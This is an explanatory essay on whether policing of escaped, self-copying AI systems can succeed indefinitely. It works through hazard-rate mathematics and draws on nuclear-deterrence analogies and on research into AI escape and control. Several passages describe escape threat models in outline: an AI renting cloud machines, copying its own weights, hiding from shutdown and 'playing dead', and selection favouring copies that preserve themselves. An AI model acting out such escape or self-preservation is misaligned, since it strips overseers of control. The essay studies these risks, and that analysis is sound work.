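# Can Defenders Stop Every Rogue AI Lineage Forever? Cumulative Risk, Required Reliability and the Singleton Question

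## What is the argument that policing rogue AI must eventually fail?

A rogue AI is an AI system that runs outside the control of any person or organisation entitled to direct it. AI safety researchers often ask whether a particular safeguard would stop a particular model from escaping human control, but some writers argue that no safeguards could keep working forever. Defenders would have to stop every rogue AI that ever appears, because a single one that succeeds might be enough to defeat them. Even a small chance of failure, repeated every year, becomes a near certainty over a long enough time.

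The argument depends on the fact that AI models can be copied. A model is a large file of numbers, called its weights, together with the ordinary code that runs them. Anyone who has the file and enough suitable computers can run as many copies as the computers will hold. An AI *escapes* when it begins to run on computers its overseers do not control. Temporarily getting out of a test environment is only a breakout. An AI can also be rogue without escaping. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes how METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, worked with four AI companies to study whether a model could start a "rogue deployment" inside the company that built it.

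Defenders trying to stop an escaped AI have to deal with a *lineage*, meaning the AI together with all its copies and modified successors. Switching off one machine may not be enough, because the AI may already have copied itself. Each copy can found a new population, so deleting 999 copies out of a thousand may only delay the AI's spread. An AI may also alter its own code or retrain itself, so copies come to differ. Defenders will tend to find the conspicuous ones first, leaving those that hide better to go on copying themselves. This is natural selection, which requires no deliberate design, and the defenders' own searches contribute to it.

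The *policing regime* is all the people, institutions and aligned AI systems (systems that reliably do what their overseers intend) that prevent, find and remove rogue lineages. It includes the engineers who guard a company's model weights, the cloud provider that checks who is renting its machines, and the investigators who trace a suspicious payment.

### The argument in premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

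1. Escapes keep happening. As long as people build capable AI systems, new rogue founders enter the world.
2. Each escape has some chance, perhaps a tiny one, of getting past the policing regime.
3. A lineage that gets past it grows exponentially, because every copy can make more copies, until it reaches *establishment*, the point at which chance losses and routine removal are unlikely to end it.
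4. The loss that follows is final. The defenders cannot recover from it, and they get no second try.
5. The chance of such a loss in each period never falls to zero.
6. Therefore, given enough time, final failure is near certain.

The *hazard rate* is the chance of final failure in the next short period, given that it has not happened yet. The first four premises are reasons to think the hazard rate is above zero today, and the fifth implies that it will stay above zero.

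As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 100 AIs escape each year, that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of founding an established lineage, and that establishment always leads to final failure. The defenders then stop 99.99% of escapes, but the chance of final failure is still about 1% a year. At that rate, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%, which leaves about a 63% chance of final failure. If only one in ten established lineages did irreparable damage, the chance of final failure over the century would drop to about 10%.

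The argument doesn't show when policing will fail. Policing eventually fails whether the annual chance of failure is 1% or one in a million, but the average wait is a century in the first case and a million years in the second. Anyone who wants to act on the argument also needs to know the annual chance of failure.

### Brighton and nuclear roulette

The best-known statement of the attacker's advantage comes from the Provisional IRA, a paramilitary group that fought British rule in Northern Ireland. On 12 October 1984, its bomb exploded in the Grand Hotel in Brighton, where members of Britain's governing Conservative Party were staying for their annual conference. The IRA had hidden the bomb there on a long timer 24 days earlier (Irish Examiner, *Thatcher saved by signing one last document*). The explosion killed five people and injured 34, according to McIntyre (2024), but the prime minister,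 Margaret Thatcher, was unhurt. In a statement afterwards, reprinted by the Irish republican paper An Phoblacht (2016), the IRA said "we only have to be lucky once" and warned "you will have to be lucky always".

The IRA's remark is correct about the asymmetry, and people who work on computer security make the same point. The campaign group PauseAI, in *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety*, notes that an attacker needs to find one vulnerability while the defender needs to find them all, and that installing a repair takes longer than launching an attack. It adds that by far most people are on the defenders' side. The remark was less accurate as a forecast. Police caught the bomber, Thatcher left office in 1990 and died of a stroke in 2013, and by then the IRA had declared its armed campaign over, so the defenders had to be lucky for a limited number of years, not "always". To use the same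 reasoning, the argument about AI must also show that the attempts continue.

There is some reason to expect rogue AIs to attack even at poor odds. An AI that expects its overseers to shut it down or delete it has little to lose, and the forum post *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that such a system may prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat. It might therefore keep trying when its prospects are bad, whereas human attackers often give up.

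The other part of the argument, that small risks add up, has a well-known precedent in the debate over nuclear deterrence. In *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War* (1985), the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman described the world as being in one of two states, armed defence or global war. Before nuclear weapons, the world entered global war in 1914 and 1939 and left it in 1918 and 1945. Hellman argued that people should now act as if the world could not return from global war, making it what probability theory calls an "absorbing state", one that a system can enter but never leave. If the chance of entering that state stays above zero, he wrote, the world must end up there.

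Hellman illustrated this with Russian roulette. With one bullet in six chambers and a fresh spin each time, the chance of death is 16.7% on the first pull, 66.5% within six pulls and 97.4% within twenty. In his slightly later essay, *Nuclear War*, the gun has 600 chambers. Someone who plays daily then has only about a 5% chance of dying in the first month, but will still almost certainly be killed if they keep playing. Hellman's trigger-pulls were small wars, crises, computer faults and false alarms. The United States alone had 3,703 low-level false alarms in the eighteen months from January 1979. None of these events was likely to start a nuclear war on its own. A steady supply of escaping AIs, each very probably harmless, is a close parallel.

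Hellman overstated his case in one respect that matters for AI. He wrote that the result holds even if the probability varies with time, but that is false in general. If the yearly risk shrinks fast enough, the total risk over all future years can be modest. In a much later chapter, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman estimated the risk of deterrence failing at around 1% a year, which makes failure more likely than not over a child's expected lifetime of 85 years. He said there that the constant rate was a modelling choice, made because nobody can tell when the dangerous periods will come. He also judged that the worst month of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of the total risk in the 66 years he was considering. A constant rate is a reasonable assumption over one lifetime when the timing of the risk is unknown, but applying it to all future time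 assumes that the risk never declines, which is the point in dispute.

Hellman also thought humanity could survive by ending the risk altogether. He added a third state to his diagram, a "world beyond war", which is absorbing too, meaning that once humanity reaches it, it stays there. An AI counterpart would be any lasting arrangement that reduces the hazard to zero. One candidate is a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

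### The argument applied to AI

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, gives the fullest academic version of the argument. It distinguishes four ways humanity might survive AI over the next few thousand years. Science might never produce extremely powerful systems, humanity might ban them, their goals might give them no reason to destroy us, or people might reliably detect and disable the ones that have such a reason. The paper calls the last of these "oversight". Oversight is broader than policing escapes, since it also covers a dangerous system that never leaves its developer's data centre, but the argument against it applies to policing escapes too.

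Cappelen and colleagues begin the argument with what they call bottlenecks, the fallible points that safety measures depend on. A human who must approve an action may miss something, a shutdown switch may jam, or an AI lie detector may misread. Each leaves some risk, and over thousands of years, across many systems in many places, these small risks accumulate unless they are perfectly correlated. They would be perfectly correlated if a single unknown fact settled every case at once, such as whether a certain kind of detector works at all. A defence that got through its first year would then get through the rest. Cappelen and colleagues reasonably assume that the cases are at least somewhat independent. They add that AI systems keep gaining power, so the risk tends to grow and old safeguards may not work on new systems.

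Cappelen and colleagues answer the objection that better AI also improves defence by arguing that safeguards will not always keep pace with new dangers. From time to time a new capability will arrive before anyone has a safeguard for it, and the risk from these periods will accumulate until it ends in destruction, even if the world is almost perfectly safe in between. They also doubt that safety would last once achieved, because developers with a safe system tend to give up some of that safety to make it more powerful.

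The argument depends mostly on the uneven race between danger and safety, which the paper makes plausible but does not demonstrate. The dangerous intervals must keep coming without getting steadily shorter or milder, because otherwise the total risk could stay low for ever. The paper's own figures are lower than the word "inevitable" would suggest. Oversight is the last of four layers, and it matters only if the other three fail. The paper gives each layer an even chance of working when the ones before it have failed, which puts the probability of destruction at 6.25%.

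That paper's argument does not depend on AIs copying themselves, but copying is the main subject of *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication and adaptation*, a 2024 forum post by the French AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie. Autonomous replication means that an AI spreads without human help. It opens an account with a cloud provider, pays for a machine, installs its own weights there and starts the new copy. Segerie's threshold is whether the AI can cover its own costs. If a suitable chip rents for a dollar an hour, an AI that steadily earns a dollar an hour can pay to keep itself running, and one that earns more can pay for more copies. The number of copies then grows roughly exponentially at first, though Segerie expects it to level off.

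Segerie believes the world passes a point of no return once such an AI can also adapt to avoid detection and shutdown. By then, people would have shared the original file too widely for anyone to delete every copy. Switching off the internet would cut the supply lines that feed cities. Even restarting every machine at the big cloud companies would leave dormant copies on private computers, and the AI "only needs to persist in one place to spread again". Selection would then favour copies that preserve themselves, including by playing dead, and would in time change their goals as well as their abilities. Segerie estimates a 60% chance that this leads to a gradual, irreversible loss of control.

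That number is a personal judgement with no calculation behind it, and the post makes an exception for early, clumsy replicators, which people might well stop. Its reasons are also more about whether anyone could eradicate a lineage than about whether the lineage would win. Rats, for example, are very hard to eradicate but have not taken over. Segerie relies on selection to get a lineage from surviving to winning, but selection needs time and resources that a hunted population may not have.

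The two works support different parts of the argument. Cappelen and colleagues argue that imperfect defences are likely to fail over a long enough period, even if the AI can't replicate. Segerie argues that a rogue AI could replicate and that its escape could be irreversible, so a single bad escape would be enough, without risk compounding over centuries.

### What it would mean to deny a premise

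The conclusion that failure is nearly certain depends on all five premises, and a critic can reject any one of them while accepting the other four. Rejecting one undermines that conclusion but does not show that the risk is small.

The premise that escapes keep happening is false if humanity stops building dangerous systems or learns to build ones with no tendency to escape. Defenders would then face a limited number of lineages and could one day stand down. The premise that every escape has a chance of success is false if many escaped AIs are too weak to matter, in which case there are far fewer real trials than escapes.

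Critics have most directly challenged the claim of exponential growth. One reply to Segerie's post argues that rogue AIs of roughly human ability would operate at the fringes of society, short of computing power and constantly evading removal, while having to improve as fast as the leading laboratories just to stay relevant. Another predicts that AI agents under company control would drive down the price of AI services until a rogue AI could no longer cover its costs. If either is right, escaped AI is a chronic nuisance that routine policing can contain. The first reply, however, makes a large exception for superintelligent systems.

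If the loss is not final, a failure does serious damage, but the defenders can rebuild and try again, as the world did after 1918 and 1945 in Hellman's diagram.

The fifth premise, that the yearly chance never falls to zero, is too weak to make failure near certain. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* quotes a reply to the nuclear version of this claim from the physicist Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the chance of war is 1% this year, and each year people cut it to 80% of what it was the year before, the chance of war over all future time is about 5%, even though the yearly risk never reaches zero. For failure to be near certain, the yearly chance must stay above some fixed floor, or at least fall slowly enough that the sum of the yearly chances grows without limit.

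## How fast does a small yearly risk add up, and how reliable would defenders have to be?

The easiest case to calculate is one where the chance of final failure is known and stays the same every year. The answers are different if the risk shrinks over time or its size is unknown, but the argument is usually about a constant risk, and this case shows how reliable defenders would have to be.

If the yearly chance of final failure is p, the defenders' chance of surviving one year is 1 − p. To survive two years, they must survive the first and then the second, which has a chance of (1 − p) × (1 − p). The chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)^n. This formula assumes only that defenders who have survived so far still have a chance p of failing in the coming year.

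| Risk per year | Survival after 10 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | Years until survival falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | effectively zero | 69 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 6,931 |
| 1 in a million | 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | about 693,000 |

The same numbers recur along the diagonals because, when the yearly risk p is small, the chance of survival depends almost entirely on p multiplied by the number of years n. If p is cut to a tenth, the chance of survival takes about ten times as long to fall to any given level.

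Neither of the first two rows is an extreme assumption. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Spread evenly, that is slightly more than 1% a year. The 0.1% row matches the yearly chance of human extinction that the Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change for the British government, assumed when it weighed future costs against present ones. According to the forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism*, this rate implies a 99.3% chance of extinction within 5,000 years and less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000. Hubinger's figure covers every way AI might kill everyone, and Stern's covers every cause of extinction, so neither is an estimate of how often the policing of rogue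 AI would fail.

### Hazard rates and cumulative hazard

A defence can fail on any day, so a year is an arbitrary unit. The hazard rate instead describes the risk at each moment. If the rate is h per year and we divide the year into k equal slices, each with a failure chance of h/k, the chance of surviving all of them is (1 − h/k)^k. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−h), which is e (about 2.718) raised to the power −h.

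If the rate changes from month to month, adding it up over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard, H. The chance of survival is exp(−H), and the chance of failure is 1 − exp(−H). With a constant yearly rate h over T years, H is h × T.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies this method to AI catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control. A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives an H of 0.12, which means a probability of about 11%. A 75% probability of catastrophe corresponds to an H of about 1.386. H and the probability are nearly equal when risks are small, but the gap widens as risks grow because probability cannot exceed 100% and H has no upper limit.

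The 75% comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its worked example, AI progresses at full speed from fully automating coding to outperforming top human experts at virtually every mental task. This takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. Gan treats these figures as judgements, not estimates, and builds a model around them in which the monthly hazard rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 over the 18 months. The hazard can exceed 1 because it is a rate, not a probability. A rate of 1.20 held steady for a month would mean about a 70% chance of catastrophe in that month. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months, but the final probability depends only on the total, so a steady 0.077 a month for 18 months would also give 75%.

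Hazards from different sources also add up, as long as each source's rate doesn't depend on the others. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals would require every leading AI company to keep the existential risk it creates below 1% per month. If three companies each ran exactly at that limit, the combined chance of catastrophe would be about 30% within a year and 42% within 18 months. The project estimates a total risk of around 40% under such a regime and acknowledges that the threshold is enormously high.

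The total risk that a monthly cap allows therefore depends on how many months it lasts. Gan's model caps the hazard for the whole industry at 0.0492 a month, which allows a 4.8% chance of catastrophe in any one month. Development may take 30 months in the model, and over that time the cap alone guarantees only that the total risk stays below about 77%. The total is far lower under the policies Gan simulates, because the hazard stays well under the cap most of the time. One policy leaves a risk of 8% even on pessimistic assumptions about safety research. Gan notes that a limit on cumulative hazard would control the overall probability directly.

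### How small the yearly risk would have to be

To find out how reliable a defence must be, start from the survival chance the defenders want and work backwards. Suppose they want a 90% chance of getting through T years. Then exp(−H) must be at least 0.9, so H can be at most −ln 0.9, which is about 0.105. Spread evenly over T years, this allows a yearly risk of 0.105/T. (The figure is slightly above 0.10 because a defence that has already failed cannot fail again in a later year.)

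For a 90% chance of survival, defenders must keep the yearly risk to about 0.105 divided by the number of years. That is about 1 in 1,000 for a century and 1 in 10 million for a million years. A defence that just meets the century target has an even chance of lasting about 660 years. For a 99% chance of survival, 0.01 replaces 0.105, so the yearly risk must be about ten times lower. For an even chance, the number is 0.69.

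By this standard, the three companies, each at its 1% monthly limit, would use up the whole allowance for a century in about three and a half months. The AI Futures Project intends these limits only for a short, dangerous transition, but a permanent policing regime would have to be far safer than anything the proposal requires.

Other industries already work to stricter limits. The AI Futures Project cites a US Federal Aviation Administration rule that an aircraft's chance of a catastrophic failure condition must not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. If a policing regime, which has to work every hour of the year, failed at the same hourly rate, its yearly risk would be about 1 in 114,000, and it would have a 90% chance of lasting about 12,000 years. Defenders could fail at more than a hundred times the rate the aviation rule allows and still meet the 90% target for a century.

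Koch reports in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* that the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested requiring developers to prove their systems safe to a defined threshold. Russell compares this with nuclear power, where people accept a one-in-a-million yearly risk of a meltdown. For extinction caused by AI, the tolerable risk might be 1 in 100 million. If that is a yearly risk, humanity would have a 90% chance of lasting about 10 million years. If it is the total for a century, the yearly limit is 1 in 10 billion. A rule based on such a number has to specify the period, because here it changes the requirement a hundredfold.

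### From years to escapes

A yearly risk is hard to use as an engineering target because defenders work by stopping individual escapes. Let N be the supply of escapes, the number of new rogue founders each year, and let q be the chance that the policing regime misses a given founder, meaning it fails to stop the lineage before establishment. Over T years there are N × T escapes. If every miss ends in final failure and misses are independent, the chance of survival is (1 − q)^(N×T). For a 90% chance of survival, q can be at most 0.105/(N × T).

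If 100 AIs escape each year, as in the earlier example, 10,000 will escape over a century. To meet the 90% target, the defenders in that example could have at most about a 1 in 100,000 chance of missing any given escape, so they would have to stop 99.999% of escapes instead of 99.99%.

Defenders can be less reliable if some missed escapes do no lasting harm. Let s be the fraction of misses that end in final failure. Each escape then causes final failure with probability q × s, so the tolerable q becomes 0.105/(s × N × T). If one miss in ten is fatal, a defence facing 100 escapes a year may miss about 1 in 10,000. If one in a hundred is fatal, it may miss about 1 in 1,000. If s were below 1 in 100,000, defenders could miss every escape for a century and still meet the target. The value of s is disputed, and it could change the result as much as any improvement in policing.

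Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, applied almost the same formula to a different danger. The model has E people or groups, each with a chance P of ending civilisation in any year. It assumes that they act independently and that civilisation never recovers from the first attack. Civilisation then survives y years with probability (1 − P)^(E×y), and its median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years. As a rough proxy for E, Sotos counted the scientists who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques in eight years, and found about 180,000. With that many, civilisation has an even chance of lasting a century only if each person's chance of destroying it is at most about 1 in 26 million per year. Sotos notes that E could also include machine intelligences with the same power.

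Sotos gave everyone the same P, and pointed out that this makes the result too optimistic. If one person is certain to attack, the low probabilities of all the others make no difference. Escaped AIs will also differ in how hard they are to stop, so the requirement applies to the average chance of a miss, and a few capable escapes can account for most of that average. If defenders in the 10,000-escape century are certain to stop 9,999 escapes but have a 10% chance of missing the last, their average chance of a miss is 1 in 100,000. That is nearly the most the requirement allows, and all of it comes from one escape. A long record of catching clumsy escapes is therefore weak evidence that defenders have met the requirement.

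The number of escapes may also grow. If it starts at an assumed 100 a year and rises by 2% a year, there would be about 32,000 escapes over the century instead of 10,000, and the tolerable chance of missing any given escape would fall to about 1 in 300,000. Defenders would face the first 10,000 escapes in 55 years.

Dependence between escapes lowers the cumulative risk. If 50 copies get out through the same flaw and a single detection method either catches them all or misses them all, they amount to one trial, and counting them as 50 exaggerates the danger. N should be the number of independent chances to fail, which may be much smaller than the number of escaped AIs.

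### Why the horizon matters most

N and T have the same effect in the formula, since doubling either one halves the tolerable chance of a miss. The horizon, T, matters more in practice because serious people choose such different values for it. Raising the survival target from 50% to 99% makes the requirement 69 times stricter, while extending the horizon from a decade to a billion years makes it 100 million times stricter. Defenders can also count escapes and try to reduce them, but they can't determine by measurement how long they should plan for.

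| Horizon | Yearly risk allowed for 90% survival | Chance of missing each escape, assuming 100 a year and every miss fatal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | about 1 in 100 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 years | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 years | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 million years | about 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 billion years | about 1 in 10 billion | about 1 in 1 trillion |

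Cappelen and colleagues' case against oversight covers the next few thousand years, so the standard of reliability they implicitly set is near the third row. For a 90% chance of surviving 3,000 years, the yearly risk can be at most about 1 in 30,000.

People disagree about the time horizon partly because they disagree about what kind of danger AI poses. Gan, following Bostrom, separates two hazards. The first comes from having a powerful model in operation and builds up with every month it runs. The second comes from moving to a stronger model and depends on how far capability advances, not on how long the advance takes, so a climb to some final level of capability carries a limited amount of it. Gan's main calculation also stops counting the first hazard once the climb is over, on the assumption that AI still under human control could by then help to align its successors. Someone who accepts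 that assumption is planning for a few dangerous years, while someone who thinks rogue AIs will need policing for as long as computers exist has to keep adding hazard every month. They could therefore agree on this year's risk and still reach opposite conclusions about the long run.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, considers a future of a billion years. To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need a constant risk of less than two in a million per century. Thorstad also observes that people alive now can reduce the risk in their own century, and perhaps in the next few, but have little influence over the risk in distant centuries. That is a good reason to set standards for defenders by the year or the century, because meeting a 90% target for the next million years would depend mainly on people and machines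 that do not yet exist.

Some natural hazards are small enough for such horizons. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* concludes that an external natural disaster is highly unlikely to annihilate life on Earth in the next billion years. Cosmic rays have been producing collisions comparable to those in particle accelerators, and far more often, so the paper uses a similar bound to put the yearly risk of an accelerator setting off such a disaster at no more than 1 in a trillion. No natural process has been testing defences against rogue AI in this way, so a claim that they are comparably reliable would need other support.

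If the defence must work indefinitely, T has no upper limit, and 0.105/T shrinks towards zero. Accepting a 1% chance of survival replaces 0.105 with 4.6, but 4.6/T also shrinks towards zero. Eubanks (2008) gives the exact result in *Survival Strategies*: if the yearly chance of survival is constant and below 1, the probability of surviving forever is zero.

Removing the risk from most sources is not enough either. Eubanks gives the example of someone who preserves data by adding an independent backup drive every year and replacing any that fail. The chance of losing every drive to ordinary faults falls so quickly that the data could last forever, but only if nothing can destroy all the drives together. Even a tiny constant yearly chance of a disaster such as a giant comet strike brings the probability of permanent survival back to zero. Similarly, a policing regime that kept getting better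 at catching escapes would still fail eventually if it faced the same small chance every year of a war or an act of sabotage that disabled all of it at once.

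## Does a risk that never ends have to end in failure?

A constant yearly risk, however small, makes eventual failure certain. But if the risk falls fast enough, defenders can face it every year forever and still have a good chance of never failing.

A risk that never ends can still leave a chance of surviving forever, because infinitely many positive numbers can have a finite sum. For example, a half plus a quarter plus an eighth, and so on, never exceeds one. Let p₁ be the chance of final failure in the first year, p₂ the chance in the second year if defenders survive the first, and so on. The chance of surviving n years is (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ). Eubanks calls a sequence of yearly chances "survivable" if this product levels off above zero as n grows. If every p is below 1, this happens exactly when p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … has a finite sum.

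The proof uses the cumulative hazard, H. A year with risk p adds −ln(1 − p) to H, which is never less than p. If the yearly risks add up to infinity, H does too, and the survival chance exp(−H) goes to zero. If the yearly risks have a finite sum, only a limited number of them can be above a half. Every other year adds at most 2p to H, so H is finite and exp(−H) is positive. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives the same condition for a risk that varies continuously, where long-term survival is possible if and only if the area under the hazard curve is finite.

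A yearly risk that falls towards zero may still fall too slowly to prevent eventual failure. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, technology makes the world more dangerous in proportion to (1 + t)^k, while safety measures divide the danger by (1 + t)². If k is 0.5, the cumulative hazard over all time is 2, which leaves a 14% chance of surviving for ever. If k is 1.5, safety still improves faster than danger grows and the hazard falls to zero, but the cumulative hazard grows without limit and failure is certain. Surviving for ever is possible only if safety improves enough to make the hazard fall faster than 1/t.

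AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, show the same pattern on a small scale. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, the philosopher Toby Ord withdrew an earlier suggestion that agents fail at a constant rate, because Gus Hamilton's analysis found that the rate drops the longer an agent has been working. But on Hamilton's fitted curves, the cumulative hazard grows roughly as time to the power 0.6. This growth has no upper limit, so every agent would eventually fail if the curves held indefinitely.

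### How fast the risk has to fall

Eubanks measures a declining risk in "years at risk", the number of years at the first year's level of risk that would be as dangerous as the whole infinite future. If each year adds b times as much to the cumulative hazard as the year before, where b is less than 1, the total over all time is the first year's hazard multiplied by 1 + b + b² + …. This sum equals 1/(1 − b), which is the number of years at risk.

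The same method works when the periods are centuries. Suppose the risk is 10% in the first century and the hazard halves each century after that, so the risk is about 5.1% in the second century and 2.6% in the third. Since b is a half, the entire future is as dangerous as two centuries at 10%, and the chance of never failing is 0.9², or 81%. More than half of the total risk comes in the first century.

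Garwin's example, a 1% risk that people cut by a fifth each year, adds up to the equivalent of five years at the initial risk, so the total is about 5%. Ord used a slower decline in *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on threats to humanity's future. In the calculation, quoted in the forum post *What is existential security*, the risk is 1% this century and falls by a tenth each century, which gives humanity a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. At a constant 1% per century, humanity would last 100 centuries on average. The post adds that a constant risk can also be acceptable if the future has an end. A risk of 1 in 100 trillion per year adds up to only about 1% over a trillion years.

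The table compares four risks that all start at 1% in the first year.

| Risk in year t | Survival after 100 years | After 10,000 years | After 1 million years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 37% | effectively zero | effectively zero | 0 |
| 0.01/t | 95% | 91% | 87% | 0 |
| 1%, cut by a fifth each year | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 0.01/t² | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

If the risk in year t is 0.01/t, failure is certain in the limit, but each tenfold increase in time adds only about 0.023 to the cumulative hazard. The chance of survival does not fall to 50% until about 7 × 10²⁹ years have passed, and the universe is only about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. A proof that a policing regime had this hazard would show that it must eventually fail, but the result would have no practical importance.

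If the risks add up to a finite sum, defenders could survive forever, but whether they probably will depends on how large the sum is. Eubanks shows that there is no limit to how many years at risk a survivable sequence can have. For example, a risk of 0.01/t^1.01, which falls only a little faster than 0.01/t, has about 100 years at risk, so the chance of never failing is about 37%.

### Many copies or one intelligent system

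Eubanks describes two ways to make yearly risks shrink fast enough. One is to make many copies, keep them independent, and count the survival of any copy as success. The other is to predict each danger well enough to avoid it.

In Eubanks's example of the growing collection of backup drives, the data have a 29% chance of lasting forever even if each drive has a 50% chance of failing every year. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, found that the collection can grow much more slowly than one copy a year. If each copy independently has a chance μ of failing in a year, the chance that all N fail together is μ^N, and the yearly chances of losing every copy have a finite sum even if N grows only logarithmically. When μ is 10%, the owner needs to add slightly more than one copy for every tenfold increase in elapsed time. Fewer than ten copies would be enough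 after a million years, as long as the owner promptly replaces any that fail.

To compare the two strategies, Eubanks invented a game in which a player lengthens its life by acting at the right moments but dies if it acts at a wrong one. Sitting a turn out is safe but gains nothing. Suppose acting is safe on every odd-numbered turn except turn 999 and its odd multiples, when it is fatal. A population of varied players loses everyone who acts on turn 999, but some players happen to sit that turn out, and they can repopulate without understanding the rule. A player with no copies sees 499 safe odd turns in a row and must work out from other evidence that acting on the next one will kill it.

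A rogue lineage can use the first strategy, copying, since it lasts as long as any of its copies does. The policing regime has to use the second, because it protects one civilisation with no backup, however many authorities share the policing. Eubanks thinks either strategy can work over the long term but considers copying more robust, because a single system must keep getting better at prediction for as long as it exists.

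The contrast is smaller in practice because copies of an AI are rarely independent. They may share a flaw, a cloud provider or a recognizable pattern of network traffic. Under Sandberg and Armstrong's formula for partly dependent copies, 100 copies of which 90 always survive or are destroyed together are only as hard to wipe out as 11 independent ones. Making more copies for protection also makes a lineage easier to notice, and Sandberg and Armstrong note that a large collection of copies can attract attackers.

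Defenders can also build redundancy into the regime. An escape is much less likely to get past several independent detection systems than past one. Sandberg and Armstrong suggest a similar arrangement for maintaining backups, with independent management systems and a higher-level system that replaces faulty ones. They expect the remaining danger to come mostly from events that hit every part at once.

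Eubanks adds a problem that applies only to the intelligent system. If it can rewrite itself, it might one day drop the rule that keeps it safe. No general method can determine, for every possible self-modifying program, whether that will happen, because Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. A policing regime that relies on self-improving AI therefore can't count on a universal test of its own future behaviour, but engineers may still prove that a particular program, or one built to a restricted design, keeps its rule. Eubanks also reduces every such system's chance of survival by an unknowable factor, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts. That step is unconvincing because nobody would choose the regime's software at random.

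### When nobody knows the size of the risk

All these calculations assume a known yearly risk, but nobody knows the hazard rate of a policing regime. Putting the average of the plausible rates into the survival formula gives badly wrong answers over long periods.

Suppose the yearly risk is constant and is either 0 or 1%, and someone thinks each possibility is 50% likely. The defenders will certainly survive 1,000 years if the risk is zero and almost certainly won't if it is 1%, so their overall chance of survival is about 50%. Putting the average risk of 0.5% a year into the formula instead gives 0.995^1000, which is less than 1%.

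The correct method is to calculate the chance of survival at each possible rate, then average those chances. Cappelen and colleagues' exception for perfectly correlated risks works the same way, because a single unknown fact (here, whether the risk is zero) determines what happens in every year. A reader commenting on the forum post *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* points out that the probability of catastrophe can't exceed the probability that the world is vulnerable to it at all.

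The post compares two forecasts that both start with a 5% chance of nuclear war in the first year. If the risk is known to be 5% every year, the chance of avoiding war for a century is 0.6%. If 5% is only a first estimate, which the forecaster lowers as peaceful years go by, the chance is 17%. With inputs the post describes as more realistic, allowing for this kind of updating raises the chance of avoiding war for a century from 24% to 43%.

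Someone who knew nothing about the defence might consider every value from 0 to 1 equally likely for s, its chance of surviving each period. The chance of surviving n periods is then the average of s^n, which is 1/(n + 1). For 99 periods that is 1%, compared with about 1 in 10³⁰ if s were known to be one half, its average value. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) traces this reasoning to Laplace, whose 1814 rule puts the chance of failing next time, after n successes in a row, at 1/(n + 2). The estimated risk falls as the run continues, but the sum of 1/(n + 2) over all n is infinite, so even on this reasoning the chance of surviving for ever is zero.

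The amount that uncertainty helps depends mostly on how much probability we give to very low risks. The yearly hazard averages 0.5% in every row of the next table. The formula in the third row, 1/(1 + 0.005t), comes from a result by Sozou. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* uses that result to explain why people and animals devalue delayed rewards.

| Belief about the constant yearly hazard | Survival after 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | For ever |
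|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% | effectively zero | 0 |
| Equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 0 |
| Exponentially distributed, so that lower rates are more likely | 67% | 17% | 2% | 0 |
| Either 0 or 1%, with equal credence | 68% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The four beliefs give similar chances of survival over a century, but over 1,000 years the highest chance is about 75 times the lowest. Only the last row leaves any chance of surviving for ever, and only because it assumes the risk might be exactly zero. In general, permanent survival is possible only if the risk might be constant at zero or might decline fast enough for its sum over all time to be finite.

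Economists know this effect from valuing the distant future. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, considered a project whose benefits arrive centuries from now, when nobody knows what interest rate will apply. Suppose it pays $1 million in 400 years, and the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, compounded continuously. The payment is worth about $18,000 today at 1% and a fraction of a cent at 5%, so its expected value is about $9,000. At the average rate of 3%, it would be worth about $6. Weitzman advises averaging the discount factors (what a future dollar is worth today), not the rates. Over very long periods, the effective rate then falls to the lowest one possible, because the higher-rate cases add almost nothing to the expected value.

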